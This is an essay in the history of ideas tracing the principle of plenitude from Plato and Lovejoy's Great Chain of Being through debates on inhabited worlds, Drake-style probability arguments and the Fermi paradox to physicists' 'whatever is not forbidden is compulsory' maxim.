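# The principle of plenitude: from Lovejoy's Great Chain of Being to multiverse reasoning

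## What the principle of plenitude says, and where Lovejoy found it

The principle of plenitude is the claim that whatever can exist does exist, somewhere or at some time. The American historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named the principle in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) and traced it from Plato to the German Romantics. For most of that history it was part of the theory of God and creation, and philosophers used it to argue that angels exist and to explain why there is evil. Similar reasoning appears today in cosmology and metaphysics. Some of these arguments require every possibility to be real, but others require only a great many trials, or just a probability for each outcome, and the three kinds are easy to confuse.

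### The chain of being

Lovejoy's book began as lectures at Harvard in 1933. In the opening lecture, on method, he compares the historian of ideas to an analytic chemist. The historian breaks a philosopher's system into "unit-ideas", as a chemist breaks down a compound, and looks for the same units in other systems, where they may be combined differently. Lovejoy thought that new units were rare, and he compared the small number of distinct philosophical ideas to the small number of distinct jokes. Some of his units are hard to pin down, such as a habit of assuming that problems have simple solutions, or the pleasure people take in hearing that All is One. Plenitude is easier to trace because it is a proposition, which Plato put forward in answer to a question.

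The "chain of being" was a picture of the universe that most educated Europeans accepted from the Middle Ages until the late eighteenth century. Lovejoy breaks it down into three ideas: plenitude, continuity and gradation. Continuity means that neighbouring kinds shade into each other without a gap. He argues that this follows from plenitude, because a missing intermediate kind would be an unrealized possibility. The stock example, which came from Aristotle, was the zoophyte, a sea creature that sits fixed to a rock like a plant. Gradation is the ranking of all kinds on one scale of excellence, from the barely existent up to God. It does not follow from plenitude alone, because a complete collection of kinds might vary in many ways with no overall order. Aristotle had already noticed that an animal superior in one respect may be inferior in another. With all three ideas, medieval philosophers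 could argue for angels without relying on the Bible, since the scale has room for finite beings above man and plenitude requires that such beings exist.

### Possible in what sense?

When Lovejoy introduces the name "principle of plenitude", he says that he will use it for more than Plato himself inferred. He combines three claims under it: no genuine potentiality of being remains unfulfilled, creation must be as extensive as the power of a perfect and inexhaustible source, and a world is better the more things it contains. These claims need not all be true together. A universe might contain every possible thing by luck, with no source behind it, and a person can love variety but think the actual world has too little of it. Even an inexhaustible source does not guarantee that everything possible exists. Fénelon, a French archbishop who wrote against Spinoza, held that God could possess a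 creative power without exercising it.

The claim about possibility has a static version, on which every possibility is real at all times, and a weaker temporal version, on which each is real at some time. For a proposition p, the temporal version reads:

If p is possible, then there is a time t at which p is true. In symbols: ◇p → ∃t p(t).

The contrapositive of the principle is that if p is never true, then p is impossible. Substituting "not p" for p gives the result that whatever is always true is necessarily true. Jaakko Hintikka and Heikki Kannisto set out the principle in this form in *Kant on "The Great Chain of Being"* (1976). (The journal first printed the paper under Hintikka's name alone and added Kannisto in an erratum.) The doctrine is strong, since it implies that if nobody ever builds a gold sphere a kilometre wide, nobody could have built one.

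An argument from many trials doesn't need the principle of plenitude and doesn't prove it. If a fair die is thrown n times, the chance of no six is (5/6)ⁿ, which falls toward zero as n grows, so in an endless series a six turns up with probability one. This result may seem to support plenitude, but it depends on assuming that the throws never stop, that they are independent, and that the chance of a six stays at one in six. If an event instead has a chance of 1/4 on the first trial and that chance halves on each later one, the event remains possible on every trial but more likely than not never happens.

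What the principle requires also depends on what "possible" means. A horse that flies by flapping its wings involves no contradiction, so if "possible" means logically possible, such a horse must exist at some time. If it means physically possible, the horse must exist only if muscle could lift half a tonne under the actual laws of nature. If it means possible given the past as well, the principle requires even less, because the animals now alive may have no way of producing flying horses even if the laws allow them. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the past allow only one future, so everything possible in this narrow sense automatically happens, and the principle holds even if the universe contains only three stones.

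How much the principle requires also depends on whether it covers kinds or individuals. If it covers kinds, one flying horse at any point in time is enough. If it covers individuals, every flying horse that could have lived must live, and so must every ordinary horse that could have been born.

### From Plato to Aquinas

Plato's *Timaeus* is a dialogue about the making of the world. Lovejoy finds in it an explanation of why a changing world exists in addition to the eternal Forms, and of how many kinds of thing that world must contain. Plato says that the maker was good, and that a good being does not begrudge anything its existence, so he wanted everything to be as like himself as possible. The model he copied contained the Form of every living kind, and an incomplete copy would have been less beautiful, so he made sure that even mortal creatures came into being.

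Lovejoy thinks the argument depends on a change in the meaning of "good". For a Platonist, the good is what needs nothing outside itself, and a being that needs nothing has no obvious reason to make a world. Plato uses the remark about envy to turn this self-sufficiency into productiveness. He also tacitly assumes that it is desirable for many imperfect things to exist. Unlike Giordano Bruno, who associated plenitude with many worlds, Plato inferred that there is exactly one, because the copy is complete and nothing remains in the model from which to make another.

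Lovejoy reads Aristotle as rejecting the principle. Aristotle's God is self-sufficient and produces nothing; other things move because they strive toward it. Aristotle also denies, in the *Metaphysics*, that everything possible must exist. Plotinus, in the third century, turned Plato's suggestion into a system. The One, his highest principle, overflows because it is perfect, much as fire gives off heat, and it goes on producing lesser things until every possible grade of being is filled. Plotinus used this idea to explain suffering as well, since he thought it better for an animal to live and be eaten than never to live. Lovejoy points out that this is true only of the sort of animal whose nature it is to be eaten, and adds that such animals are "needed to make up the set."

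Christian philosophers inherited the argument, but it conflicted with their belief that God was free to create or not. If goodness compels God to make everything possible, God had no choice. Peter Abelard accepted this in the twelfth century. He reasoned that creating takes God no effort, so a God who could have made more good things and did not would be grudging. God therefore could not have made more than he did, or anything different. It follows that God ought not to prevent evil, a doctrine Bernard of Clairvaux listed among Abelard's heresies. Peter Lombard, whose *Sentences* was a theology textbook for centuries, replied that a world that could not be better would be the equal of its creator.

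Thomas Aquinas tried to preserve both the value of variety and God's freedom in creating. He praised variety for its own sake, arguing that although an angel is better than a stone, a universe with both is better than one with angels only. Yet he also held that God can will anything except himself not to exist, and could have made a better universe by adding to this one. *The universe would not be perfect without randomness* (2015), a quantum physicist's reading of Aquinas, quotes his attempt at a compromise, which was that providence has its reasons, but they presuppose God's will. Lovejoy sees only evasion in Aquinas's reasoning, ending in open self-contradiction.

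Hintikka and Kannisto, following Simo Knuuttila, read Aquinas more charitably. On their reading, he separates natural possibilities, which people know from things that have actually existed, from absolute possibilities, which are whatever involves no contradiction. The temporal version of the principle holds only for natural possibilities. This makes his claims about possibility consistent, but it doesn't answer Abelard, who would still ask why God's goodness realizes only the natural ones.

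### Spinoza, Leibniz and things that cannot exist together

Spinoza, in the seventeenth century, accepted the conclusion that the theologians had avoided. He argued that God's intellect contains every consistent idea, and that nothing in God could be a reason for giving existence to some of them and not others. So they all exist, as necessarily as the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. He also gave a shorter argument from the principle of sufficient reason, the principle that everything has a reason. If this applies to non-existence too, then a thing exists unless something prevents it, and only a contradiction could prevent it.

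Lovejoy takes Spinoza to hold the static version, against commentators who thought he meant only that everything exists sooner or later. The static version is hard to defend because individual things come and go. Others who believed in a full universe could answer that every species always exists, even though its individual members do not. Spinoza could not give this answer because he usually argued directly to individuals, not species.

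Leibniz agreed that everything has a sufficient reason but wanted to leave God a choice, so he introduced the idea of compossibility. Things are compossible if they can exist together in one world. An all-white room and an all-black room are each possible, but one room cannot be both at once. Leibniz thought that possible things likewise fall into sets, and that God can create only one set and chooses the best.

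Leibniz admitted that nobody yet knew what makes things incompossible, since all purely positive qualities seem compatible with each other. Bertrand Russell suggested that the answer lies in laws of nature, and Lovejoy cautiously accepts this. On this view, every possible world must have uniform laws, so an orbit that breaks the inverse-square law of gravity may be possible in some world, but not in one where that law holds. Compossibility limits only what can exist together in a single world. It does not rule out the view that all possible worlds exist, which the philosopher David Lewis held. He used "plenitude" for a thesis about the whole collection of worlds.

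Hintikka and Kannisto say that Leibniz emphatically rejected the principle, and they note that he attacked a similar assumption in Descartes as the basis of atheism. Leibniz's own words support their reading: "there necessarily are species which never have existed and never will exist." *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) describes his possibles as striving toward existence, though not all of them attain it.

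Lovejoy himself quotes the sentence about missing species but still puts Leibniz close to Spinoza, because Leibniz identified the best world with the fullest one and held that a perfect God could not have chosen any world but the best. Leibniz measured fullness by the variety of creatures, not their rank, since otherwise God would have done better to give the crocodiles' space to human beings. He called God's choice of the best world a moral necessity rather than a metaphysical one, but Lovejoy thinks the distinction has no logical substance.

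If Lovejoy is right about that, the worlds God passed over were never possible, and nothing possible is missing. So the dispute is over whether something consistent in itself still counts as possible if God's nature rules it out. Leibniz said it does. It seems fairer to take him at his word and credit him with a different principle, that the actual world contains as much as can exist together.

### Optimism, and fullness over time

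"Optimism" in the eighteenth century meant the thesis that this is the best of all possible worlds, and an optimist could still think poorly of what happens in it. Lovejoy's main example is *De origine mali* (1702) by William King, later Archbishop of Dublin, which Lovejoy thinks probably lies behind the argument of Pope's *Essay on Man*. King starts from the claim that created things cannot be perfect, because a second perfect being would just be God again. But God is good, so he prefers imperfect things to none, and because his goodness is infinite, he creates every grade of them. King uses this to explain why each creature lacks what it does, so that a man, for example, has no wings because he fills the place of a man.

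Pain needs more explanation, and King attributes it to crowding. He argues that living things require matter that moves in contrary directions, which causes collisions and decay, and that souls joined to such bodies suffer from both. Even heaven, he says, is full and cannot conveniently admit newcomers until some of its residents leave.

This argument depends on the claim about value, because the claim that every possibility is real does not alone imply that the result is good or bad. Voltaire, writing after the Lisbon earthquake, objected that the optimists made evil worse by proving it inevitable. If the whole is perfect because it contains every grade of imperfection, nobody can hope to improve anything.

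Fossils were also a problem for the static version. The English botanist John Ray reported in 1703 that philosophers were unwilling to admit that whole species of shellfish had disappeared, because the loss of a species would leave the universe incomplete. The temporal version avoids this problem because it requires only that each species exist at some time. Kragh, in *Physics and the Totalitarian Principle* (2019), connects the shift to the temporal version with the growth of evolutionary ideas in the late eighteenth century. Lovejoy traces it to earlier hopes about the afterlife. Joseph Addison, in the *Spectator* in 1711, described an endless ascent open to all souls at once. A static chain doesn't allow this. Edmund Law, who translated King's book in 1731, pointed out that a soul could rise in a full chain only if another fell and left a vacancy. In 1755 Kant extended the idea of gradual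 ascent to the cosmos, describing a primitive matter so rich that over eternity it develops into everything that can be. By the early nineteenth century Friedrich Schelling was writing of a God who himself comes into being through nature and history.

These writers believed more than the temporal version stated above, which allows possibilities to come true in any order and drop out again. They also believed that the chain fills up over time, progressing from less to more, and this raises a new problem. If the process never began, it has already had infinite time, so it is unclear why it is not finished. Lovejoy borrows an illustration from the philosopher Josiah Royce, who says that a man shovelling sand on a beach who claims to have been at it from all eternity must have been infinitely lazy. If the process did begin, its starting date is a brute fact of the sort that believers in sufficient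 reason wanted to exclude.

Lovejoy concludes that the history of the idea of the chain, so far as the idea presupposed a completely rational universe, is "the history of a failure", and that the world just happens to contain what it contains. This is a good argument against people who think there is a reason for everything, but not against those who hold the temporal version only as a hypothesis about what happens, without claiming to know why.

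### Hintikka's objections

Hintikka and Kannisto think "plenitude" is a misleading name. The principle equates possibilities with their realizations, so one can accept it by believing either in a very rich world or in very few possibilities. In the second case, it is as much a principle of paucity as of plenitude. They complain that Lovejoy looked almost entirely at the rich worlds.

Kant is Hintikka and Kannisto's test case. He accepted the principle in 1755. By 1763 he had separated possibilities, which he located in God's thought, from God's will, and he no longer saw a reason why all of them should be realized. In 1770 he rejected the claim that everything contingent must at some time fail to exist, and with it the temporal version of the principle. The principle returns in a qualified form in the *Critique of Pure Reason* because Kant limits "possible" to what human beings could experience,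 without supposing that any more exists than before. Hintikka and Kannisto concede that they cannot find a completely unequivocal endorsement of it in his mature work, but the case shows well enough how the principle can survive if the possible is defined more narrowly.

Their point about the name seems right, though they keep using it for lack of a better one. Their point also suggests that philosophers who gave up the principle at the end of the Middle Ages may have done so because they were considering a wider range of possibilities. They had begun to reason about whatever is free of contradiction, whereas Aristotle's followers had considered only what nature allows.

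They also say that Lovejoy has Plato and Aristotle "upside down": Aristotle is much closer to accepting the principle, and Plato to rejecting it. Hintikka had argued for his view of Aristotle at length in *Time and Necessity* (1973). A central text for that view is in the ninth book of the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle objects to calling a thing possible and adding that it will never be, though scholars dispute how broadly he meant the objection. Lovejoy quotes other passages from the same work for his own view, but the two sets may conflict less than they seem to. For Aristotle, a particular thing can perish with a capacity unused, but a kind of event that never occurs in an eternal world is not really possible. On that reading, he denied the principle for individuals and held it for kinds, and Lovejoy's flat statement that he rejected it is too simple.

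Hintikka's deeper objection was to method. His presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, also from 1976, criticized the whole approach by unit-ideas. In Knight's (2012) summary, plenitude is not a basic unit, because expressing it takes several other concepts, and it did not mean the same thing in classical Athens as in eighteenth-century Germany. Knight finds both points correct on the face of it. Moltke Gram and Richard Martin replied to Hintikka in *The Perils of Plenitude* (1980). In the passage Knight quotes, they suggest treating the principle as a class of laws with similar structures.

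Dunn (1968), in *The Identity of the History of Ideas*, reports a more general complaint, common among historians, that histories of ideas read like sagas in which abstractions do all the great deeds. Lovejoy has a partial defence, because he prints long extracts from his authors, so readers can check what Abelard or King argued. This doesn't justify his choice of authors, and Kragh remarks that readers will look in vain for Newton, Euler, Laplace or Lavoisier.

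Gram and Martin's reply means giving up the comparison with chemistry, since a class of similar laws is not an element. Most of Lovejoy's history does not depend on that comparison. He can still show that King's defence of a world that contains suffering repeats Plotinus nearly step by step. But the shared name "principle of plenitude" is no evidence that Spinoza and the later Kant believed the same thing. Spinoza held that everything free of contradiction exists, whereas Kant counted as possible only what someone could come across in experience.

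## How the principle fed belief in inhabited worlds

Pluralism is the belief that there are many worlds like the Earth, usually inhabited ones. It is much older than the telescope, and people came to it by two arguments. The ancient atomists inferred other worlds from an endless supply of matter, whereas Christian writers inferred them from a creator without limits. Only the theological argument depends on the principle of plenitude, though historians often put both under that heading.

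### Endless atoms and an unlimited creator

Epicurus set out the atomist argument in a letter to Herodotus around 300 BC. He reasoned that atoms are infinite in number and that any one world uses up only finitely many of them, so nothing prevents there being infinitely many worlds, some like ours and some unlike it. *A brief social history of astrobiology in Ibero-america* (2010) quotes him as adding that all of them contain living creatures and plants. Crowe (1997) explains in *A History of the Extraterrestrial Life Debate* that each of these worlds was a separate cosmos with its own earth at the centre, rather than a planet, and was probably too far away for us to see.

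If nothing prevents other worlds from existing, it follows only that they are possible. Infinitely many atoms might have formed one world and an endless drift of dust. Lucretius, the Roman poet who put Epicurus's physics into verse, tried to show that other worlds must exist, arguing that things are bound to happen where there is plenty of matter, room for it, and nothing in the way. Crowe counts the atomists as believers in plenitude, with the infinity of atoms in the place of God, and INTERS's *Extraterrestrial life* (2008), an encyclopedia article on science and religion, does much the same. But Lucretius's argument relies on many trials, with regions of space in place of throws of a die, and does not need plenitude.

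The theological argument has two steps: God can make many worlds, and God makes whatever he can. In 1277 Étienne Tempier, the bishop of Paris, condemned the proposition that the First Cause cannot make many worlds, which in effect obliged the university's teachers to accept the first step. Jean Buridan, Nicole Oresme and William of Ockham later found faults in Aristotle's case for a single world. All three still concluded that there is only one, because they did not accept the second step.

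Nicholas of Cusa came close to accepting the principle. In *Of Learned Ignorance* (1440) he put inhabitants on the Moon, the Sun and the other stars, because he would rather suppose that every region was inhabited than that so much of the heavens was empty. He added that we can know nothing about these beings. The Church later made him a cardinal. A century and a half later, Giordano Bruno accepted the principle without reserve, arguing that an infinite God must have an infinite effect. *Evolution of the problem "search for life in the Universe"* (2012) quotes a passage in which God is glorified "not in only one Sun, but in countless suns". The Church burned Bruno in 1600, though Crowe thinks his denial of Christ's divinity weighed more with the authorities than his cosmology.

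Many later pluralists relied not on plenitude but on the premise that God wastes nothing. *The search for life and a new logic* (2020) reconstructs their reasoning: the Earth was made for humans, the creator would not have made the other worlds without a purpose, and so each of them was made for its own inhabitants. Crowe (2016), in *William Whewell, the Plurality of Worlds, and the Modern Solar System*, paraphrases plenitude in this way, but the two premises have different implications. Barren planets are possible, so a universe that contained every possibility would contain them too, perhaps in enormous numbers. Plenitude implies only that there is at least one inhabited world of each possible kind. To conclude that Jupiter in particular is inhabited, a pluralist needs a premise about what planets are for.

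### Plenitude or Copernicus?

Lovejoy argued that the new picture of the universe, with its countless suns and inhabited planets, came less from Copernican astronomy than from philosophical and theological premises, above all plenitude. Good evidence supports him. Cusa wrote about inhabited worlds a century before Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, and Copernicus never mentioned life elsewhere in print. Accepting his system did not make people pluralists either. Galileo was cautious, and Kepler, who did as much as anyone to establish the system, disliked Bruno's universe and tried to design one in which the Earth kept its primacy.

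Kepler also had astronomical reasons to oppose pluralism. *The Challenging History of Other Earths* (2023) counts him, with Jacques Cassini and William Whewell, among those who opposed it on the basis of what was solid science in their time. Astronomers then believed that they could see the stars as small discs. If the Earth moved, the stars had to be extremely far away, because they showed no visible shift over the year. At that distance, a star would have to be vastly larger than the Sun to appear as a disc of that size. So for a while, Copernican astronomy and the best available measurements together were evidence against the idea that the stars are suns.

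The idea of plenitude had been available since Plato without leading to belief in inhabited planets, and Plato himself inferred a single world from it. Crowe holds that Copernicus did more than anyone else after the Middle Ages to make room for belief in extraterrestrials, because he turned the Earth into a planet and so suggested that planets might be earths. Before that, a believer in plenitude could fill the heavens with angels and leave no gap. *Worlds and Systems in Early Modern Europe* (2013) treats the structure of the universe as the core of the pluralist tradition and life on other bodies as a side effect. Lovejoy's appeal to plenitude seems right about why Bruno wanted an infinity of worlds. It seems too strong as an explanation of why educated people two centuries later expected Mars and Venus to be inhabited, because that expectation depended on the Earth being a planet like them.

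That expectation relied on what astronomers now call the Copernican principle, the assumption that our situation is typical. Christiaan Huygens argued in 1698 that if only the Earth had rational creatures, it would have too great an advantage over the other planets. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued similarly in 1785 from the likeness between the Earth and the other planets. DiLauro (2024) treats Reid's argument as a forerunner of today's "mediocrity principle". In *The Astrobiological Landscape*, Ćirković (2012) distinguishes a narrow sense of the principle, in which the Earth, the solar system and the Galaxy are not special among similar objects, from a broader one, in which we are also typical as observers.

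The Copernican principle and plenitude are independent. A universe of ten planets, all much like ours, would satisfy the Copernican principle while leaving most possibilities unrealized. An infinite universe might realize every possibility and still make inhabited planets so rare that ours was an exception. The Copernican principle concerns how common planets like ours are, and arguments from it are only as strong as the resemblance they assume between Earth and other planets. Huygens assumed such a resemblance, though his book included a fairly accurate diagram of how much the planets differ in size.

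The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković connects Bruno's worlds with a modern relative of plenitude, the principle of fecundity, which is the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for the claim that all possibilities are independently realized. *On the First Anthropic Argument in Astrobiology* describes the universe of Bruno and of Bernard de Fontenelle, whose popular dialogue on the plurality of worlds appeared in 1686, as an ensemble of planetary systems. A strange feature of our own system may then need no special cause, since some system in the ensemble will have it. Fontenelle explained the tilted orbits of comets partly in this way. Ćirković wonders whether philosophers would think better of such explanations today if scientists had not assumed a single world, in both the planetary and the cosmological sense, from Newton's time until recently.

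The history does not support this for planets. Pluralism was at its height in the century and a half after Newton. Most pluralists of that period did not believe in barren worlds. An explanation by observer selection needs a contrast between places with observers and places without them, and someone who thinks that God has peopled every planet has no such contrast to use.

### Dick's census and Whewell's attack

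By the late eighteenth century, pluralism was the common view among astronomers. William Herschel, the discoverer of Uranus, wrote in 1780 that the Moon was almost certainly inhabited, and he later published observations that he took as signs of life on the Sun. Both critics and defenders of Christianity used the idea. Thomas Paine argued in *The Age of Reason* that a God with millions of worlds to look after would hardly have come to die on this one, and that a thinking person must therefore give up Christianity. Evangelical preachers responded by using extraterrestrial life in their own arguments for Christianity.

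Thomas Dick, a Scot who wrote popular books on astronomy and religion, was the most energetic of these writers. In 1828 he calculated that the visible creation contains 2,400,000,000 inhabited worlds. In *Celestial Scenery* (1837) he gave the population of the solar system as 21,894,974,404,480. He took the surface area of each body and assumed that people live on it as densely as in England, at 280 to the square mile. This gave Jupiter nearly seven trillion people and the rings of Saturn, the largest entry, more than eight trillion, some of them on the rings' edges. Dick's arithmetic is fine, but his only basis for assuming that anybody lives in these places was his conviction that God would not have made so much surface for nothing.

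Many readers also believed in inhabited worlds. In 1835 a New York newspaper reported that John Herschel, William's son and Britain's leading astronomer, had seen intelligent beings on the Moon through his telescope, and nearly everyone believed it. Crowe thinks the journalist, Richard Locke, meant the articles as satire, mainly of Dick.

William Whewell, the Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, attacked pluralism in an anonymous book of 1853, *Of the Plurality of Worlds*. He relied mainly on the inverse-square laws, by which gravity, light and heat fall to a quarter when the distance doubles. Mercury receives about seven times as much sunlight per unit of area as the Earth, and Uranus less than one three-hundredth as much. Whewell concluded from such figures that the Sun has a narrow "temperate zone" in which life can flourish, close to what astronomers now call the habitable zone. He thought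 Jupiter could support, at most, sluggish gelatinous creatures floating in cold water.

Little of this was new. Newton had worked out that people on Jupiter would weigh more than twice what they weigh here, and John Herschel had printed the figures for sunlight in 1833. Herschel drew the opposite conclusion from them, that God's benevolence must provide for an immense diversity of creatures. This shows how hard the old assumption was to refute, since if every grade of creature exists, a hostile planet is only the home of a grade we have not met.

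Whewell's best argument attacked the premise that a planet without intelligent inhabitants would be wasted. Geologists had shown that the Earth had no intelligent inhabitants for most of its history. If God could leave the Earth without them for so long and waste nothing, he could also leave other planets without them. This argument removes the main reason for thinking that other planets are inhabited, though it doesn't prove that they aren't.

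Whewell had earlier endorsed pluralism. An unfinished manuscript that Crowe found suggests he changed his mind because he came to see a conflict between inhabited worlds and the Christian doctrine of redemption. In the book, however, Whewell argued from observation and calculation. He wrongly rejected the view that certain faint patches in the sky are systems of stars like the Milky Way. He also suggested that double stars are unlikely to have stable planetary systems, but astronomers have since found planets in many of them.

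His book prompted twenty books and more than fifty journal articles, and 72 percent of the published responses opposed him. John Herschel, one of the best scientists in Europe, was still using the chain of being in 1853. He replied in a friendly letter that he could not accept that there are not "some dozen or two grades of intellectual and moral creatures" between humans and angels.

In 1875 the astronomer Richard Proctor granted Whewell that most planets, and even most solar systems, have no intelligent life at present. But he thought every planet passes through a hot youth, a habitable middle age and a decrepit old age like the Moon's, so each supports life at some time. Proctor had moved from the static version of plenitude to the temporal one, as the naturalists did when they had to admit that species die out. He also argued that among millions of millions of suns, millions must have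 inhabited planets circling them now.

### The argument from large numbers

Proctor's second argument is still the most popular reason for believing in extraterrestrials. Suppose that there are N planets, and that each independently has the same chance p of producing intelligent life. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and the expected number of successes is Np. Let N be 10¹¹, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way. If p is 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, the expected number is 100 and at least one success is practically certain. If p is 10⁻¹³, the expected number is 0.01, and the chance of even one success is about one percent. Both values of p are too small for anyone to have intuitions about, and nobody can at present measure which is nearer the truth.

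For a given p, a larger N increases the expected number of successes, but a smaller p can cancel the gain. With 10²² stars, which is nearer the number in the observable universe, a p of 10⁻¹³ gives a billion successes, but a p of 10⁻²⁴ again gives 0.01. The number of stars therefore can't settle the question without an estimate of p. Published estimates accordingly vary widely. Frank Drake, who in 1961 expressed the problem as a product of factors, now called the Drake equation, arrived at about 100,000 communicating civilizations in our galaxy, while INTERS reports other estimates as low as one for every 300 galaxies.

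The philosopher Roy Mash examined the argument in *Big Numbers and Induction in the Case for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1993). He found that its defenders nearly always appeal openly to big numbers but rely covertly on a generalization from one case, the Earth. The big number makes the generalization look safer than it is. Mash thought believers and sceptics were left with conflicting intuitions that present knowledge could not settle.

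People can also go wrong by averaging their estimates of p before using the formula. Suppose that someone thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹³. The uncertainty applies to all the planets at once, so if p is the lower figure, it is low everywhere, and adding stars does not average the uncertainty away. The right calculation applies the formula to each value and averages the results, near 100 percent and 1 percent, to get about 50 percent. Putting the average p, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, into the formula instead makes life elsewhere in the Galaxy look certain.

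David Kipping and Geraint Lewis, in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), turn ignorance of this kind into an argument that intelligent life is probably either very common or very rare. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) They treat the Galaxy like a dish in which colonies appear and die out. Let λ be the ratio of the birth rate of civilizations to their death rate. When births and deaths balance, the fraction of suitable places that are occupied is

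F = λ / (1 + λ)

A λ of 0.01 fills about 1 percent of the places and a λ of 100 about 99 percent. Only values between 0.1 and 10 fill between roughly 9 and 91 percent. If λ could lie anywhere across twenty powers of ten, each equally likely, it has a one in ten chance of falling in that range. Since the sky does not look full, Kipping and Lewis conclude that optimists must hope for a rather finely tuned λ.

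The argument depends on spreading belief evenly over powers of ten, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance but not a finding about biology. Even a "nearly empty" Galaxy could have many civilizations. If only one in a million of 10¹¹ suitable places were occupied, there would still be 100,000 civilizations, as many as in Drake's estimate.

### Arguing from what is missing

By the same reasoning, if a hypothesis implies that something should be plentiful and it isn't, that is evidence against the hypothesis. Ćirković, in *Ancient Origins of a Modern Anthropic Cosmological Argument*, finds a clear early example in the fifth book of Lucretius's poem. Lucretius asks why, if earth and sky had always existed, no poets sang of events before the Theban war and the fall of Troy, and where so many heroic deeds have gone. He concludes that the world is young. In 1978 the physicist Paul Davies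 made a similar objection to a model of an infinitely old universe, asking why technological communities of unlimited age do not inhabit it. Frank Tipler developed the idea mathematically.

Lucretius's argument against an eternal world assumes that people in earlier ages would have done memorable things and that some record of them would have survived. The second assumption is the weak one, since floods and fires might destroy every record. Lucretius saw this and replied that a world which suffers such disasters can also perish altogether. Several centuries earlier, Empedocles had described a universe that has no beginning but avoids Lucretius's objection. In Ćirković's reading, its cycles pass through states in which no life can survive, so no civilization grows arbitrarily old.

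Fermi's paradox has the same form, but concerns visitors instead of poets. *Velika tišina* (Ćirković, 2020), the Serbian edition of *The Great Silence*, recounts that after a conversation about flying saucers at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch where everybody was. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. A species travelling at one percent of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years, and the Galaxy is roughly a thousand times older than that. If there were many civilizations, some should be here by now.

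Ćirković adds a second timescale, which Fermi did not have. Using Charles Lineweaver's 2001 work, he puts the peak in the formation of Earth-like planets 1.7 ± 0.7 billion years before the Earth formed, and says that later studies widened the gap. This makes the paradox hard to resolve by assuming slow ships, because even at a hundredth of the speed above, the crossing would take a billion years, which is less than this typical head start.

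Life on an older planet may not be further along in its evolution, however. Daniel Mills and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that the timing of human evolution may have followed changes in the Earth's surface environment, such as the rise of oxygen. Their argument weakens the inference from older planets to older civilizations, but it does not affect the crossing time. According to the summary in an *Annotated bibliography* (2023) of the philosophy of astrophysics, Ćirković himself argued in 2006 that the universe grows more hospitable with time and that it is still too early for the silence to be a genuine paradox. This is hard to reconcile with his later emphasis on the age of planets, unless many of the older ones were unfit for complex life for a long time.

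The simplest response to Fermi is that nobody else exists. Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) cites Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch's point that there would then be no paradox. The "zoo hypothesis", which John Ball named in 1973, holds instead that civilizations are common but have set us aside in a kind of wilderness reserve. If they decide independently, this becomes less likely the more of them there are. With a thousand civilizations, each 99 percent likely to leave us alone, the chance that all of them do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The hypothesis therefore requires a common authority or some other reason for them all to behave alike.

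If interstellar travel were impossible, that would explain why we have no visitors, but not why astronomers have found no signals or large-scale engineering. Ćirković therefore prefers a stronger version of Fermi's paradox that covers all such traces. In *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind* (2016), he remarks that belief in a creator who gave many stars inhabited planets, with no favourites among them, faces perhaps a stronger form of the paradox than any naturalistic view. A naturalist can always answer Fermi by making p smaller, whereas a theological pluralist such as Dick, who put Jupiter's population at seven trillion, was already committed to abundant life.

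## Modern theories on which many or all possibilities are real

Physicists have a maxim that resembles the principle of plenitude: whatever is not forbidden is compulsory. They mean that a process will happen sooner or later unless a law of nature rules it out. Many call this the "totalitarian principle" and credit it to Murray Gell-Mann, one of the physicists who proposed quarks. Kragh argues in *Physics and the Totalitarian Principle* that the attribution is essentially a myth.

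### Whatever is not forbidden

In a 1956 footnote, Gell-Mann assumed that among certain strongly interacting particles, any process that no conservation law forbids takes place with appreciable probability. He compared this to a totalitarian state, where "Anything that is not compulsory is forbidden." He added that the assumption was somewhat dangerous, since undiscovered laws might forbid some of the processes. The maxim's familiar wording comes from a notice over an ants' tunnel in T. H. White's novel *The Once and Future King*. Gell-Mann can't have borrowed it, because White first published that passage in 1958. Kragh finds the first general statement of the maxim in physics in a 1960 essay by Mael Melvin.

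Kragh also mistakenly calls Gell-Mann's sentence the converse of the maxim. "Not compulsory, so forbidden" and "not forbidden, so compulsory" are logically equivalent, since both deny that anything is merely permitted. So Gell-Mann did state the maxim, but only for one class of particles and with a warning.

The best-known positive use of such reasoning is older. In 1931 Paul Dirac showed that quantum mechanics leaves room for a magnetic monopole, a particle with a north or a south pole but not both. He wrote that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it." He also had a better argument than mere possibility. If a monopole with magnetic charge g exists anywhere, quantum mechanics requires every electric charge e to satisfy

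eg = n/2

where n is a whole number and the units make Planck's constant (divided by 2π) and the speed of light equal to one. Electric charge would then have to come in equal steps, as it does. Mitsou (2026), in *Magnetic monopoles*, reports that extensive searches have still not found one.

The failure to find monopoles hardly counts against the maxim. Grand unified theories, which treat the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as aspects of a single force, predict monopoles too heavy for any accelerator to make. Guth adds in *Eternal inflation and its implications* that inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe, would have diluted them to a negligible density. No failed search can refute the bare claim that monopoles exist somewhere, at some time, because they could exist where we haven't looked.

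The negative use has been more productive. If a process that known laws allow never happens, physicists look for another law that forbids it. Around 1960, theories predicted that about one muon in 10,000 should decay into an electron and a photon, but experimenters never saw this happen. The explanation was that neutrinos come in two kinds, one associated with the electron and one with the muon, and a 1962 experiment confirmed it. This inference requires only a predicted rate and enough trials, not that every possibility be real. In a million decays, physicists would have expected about a hundred of the missing kind, so seeing none was strong evidence against the prediction.

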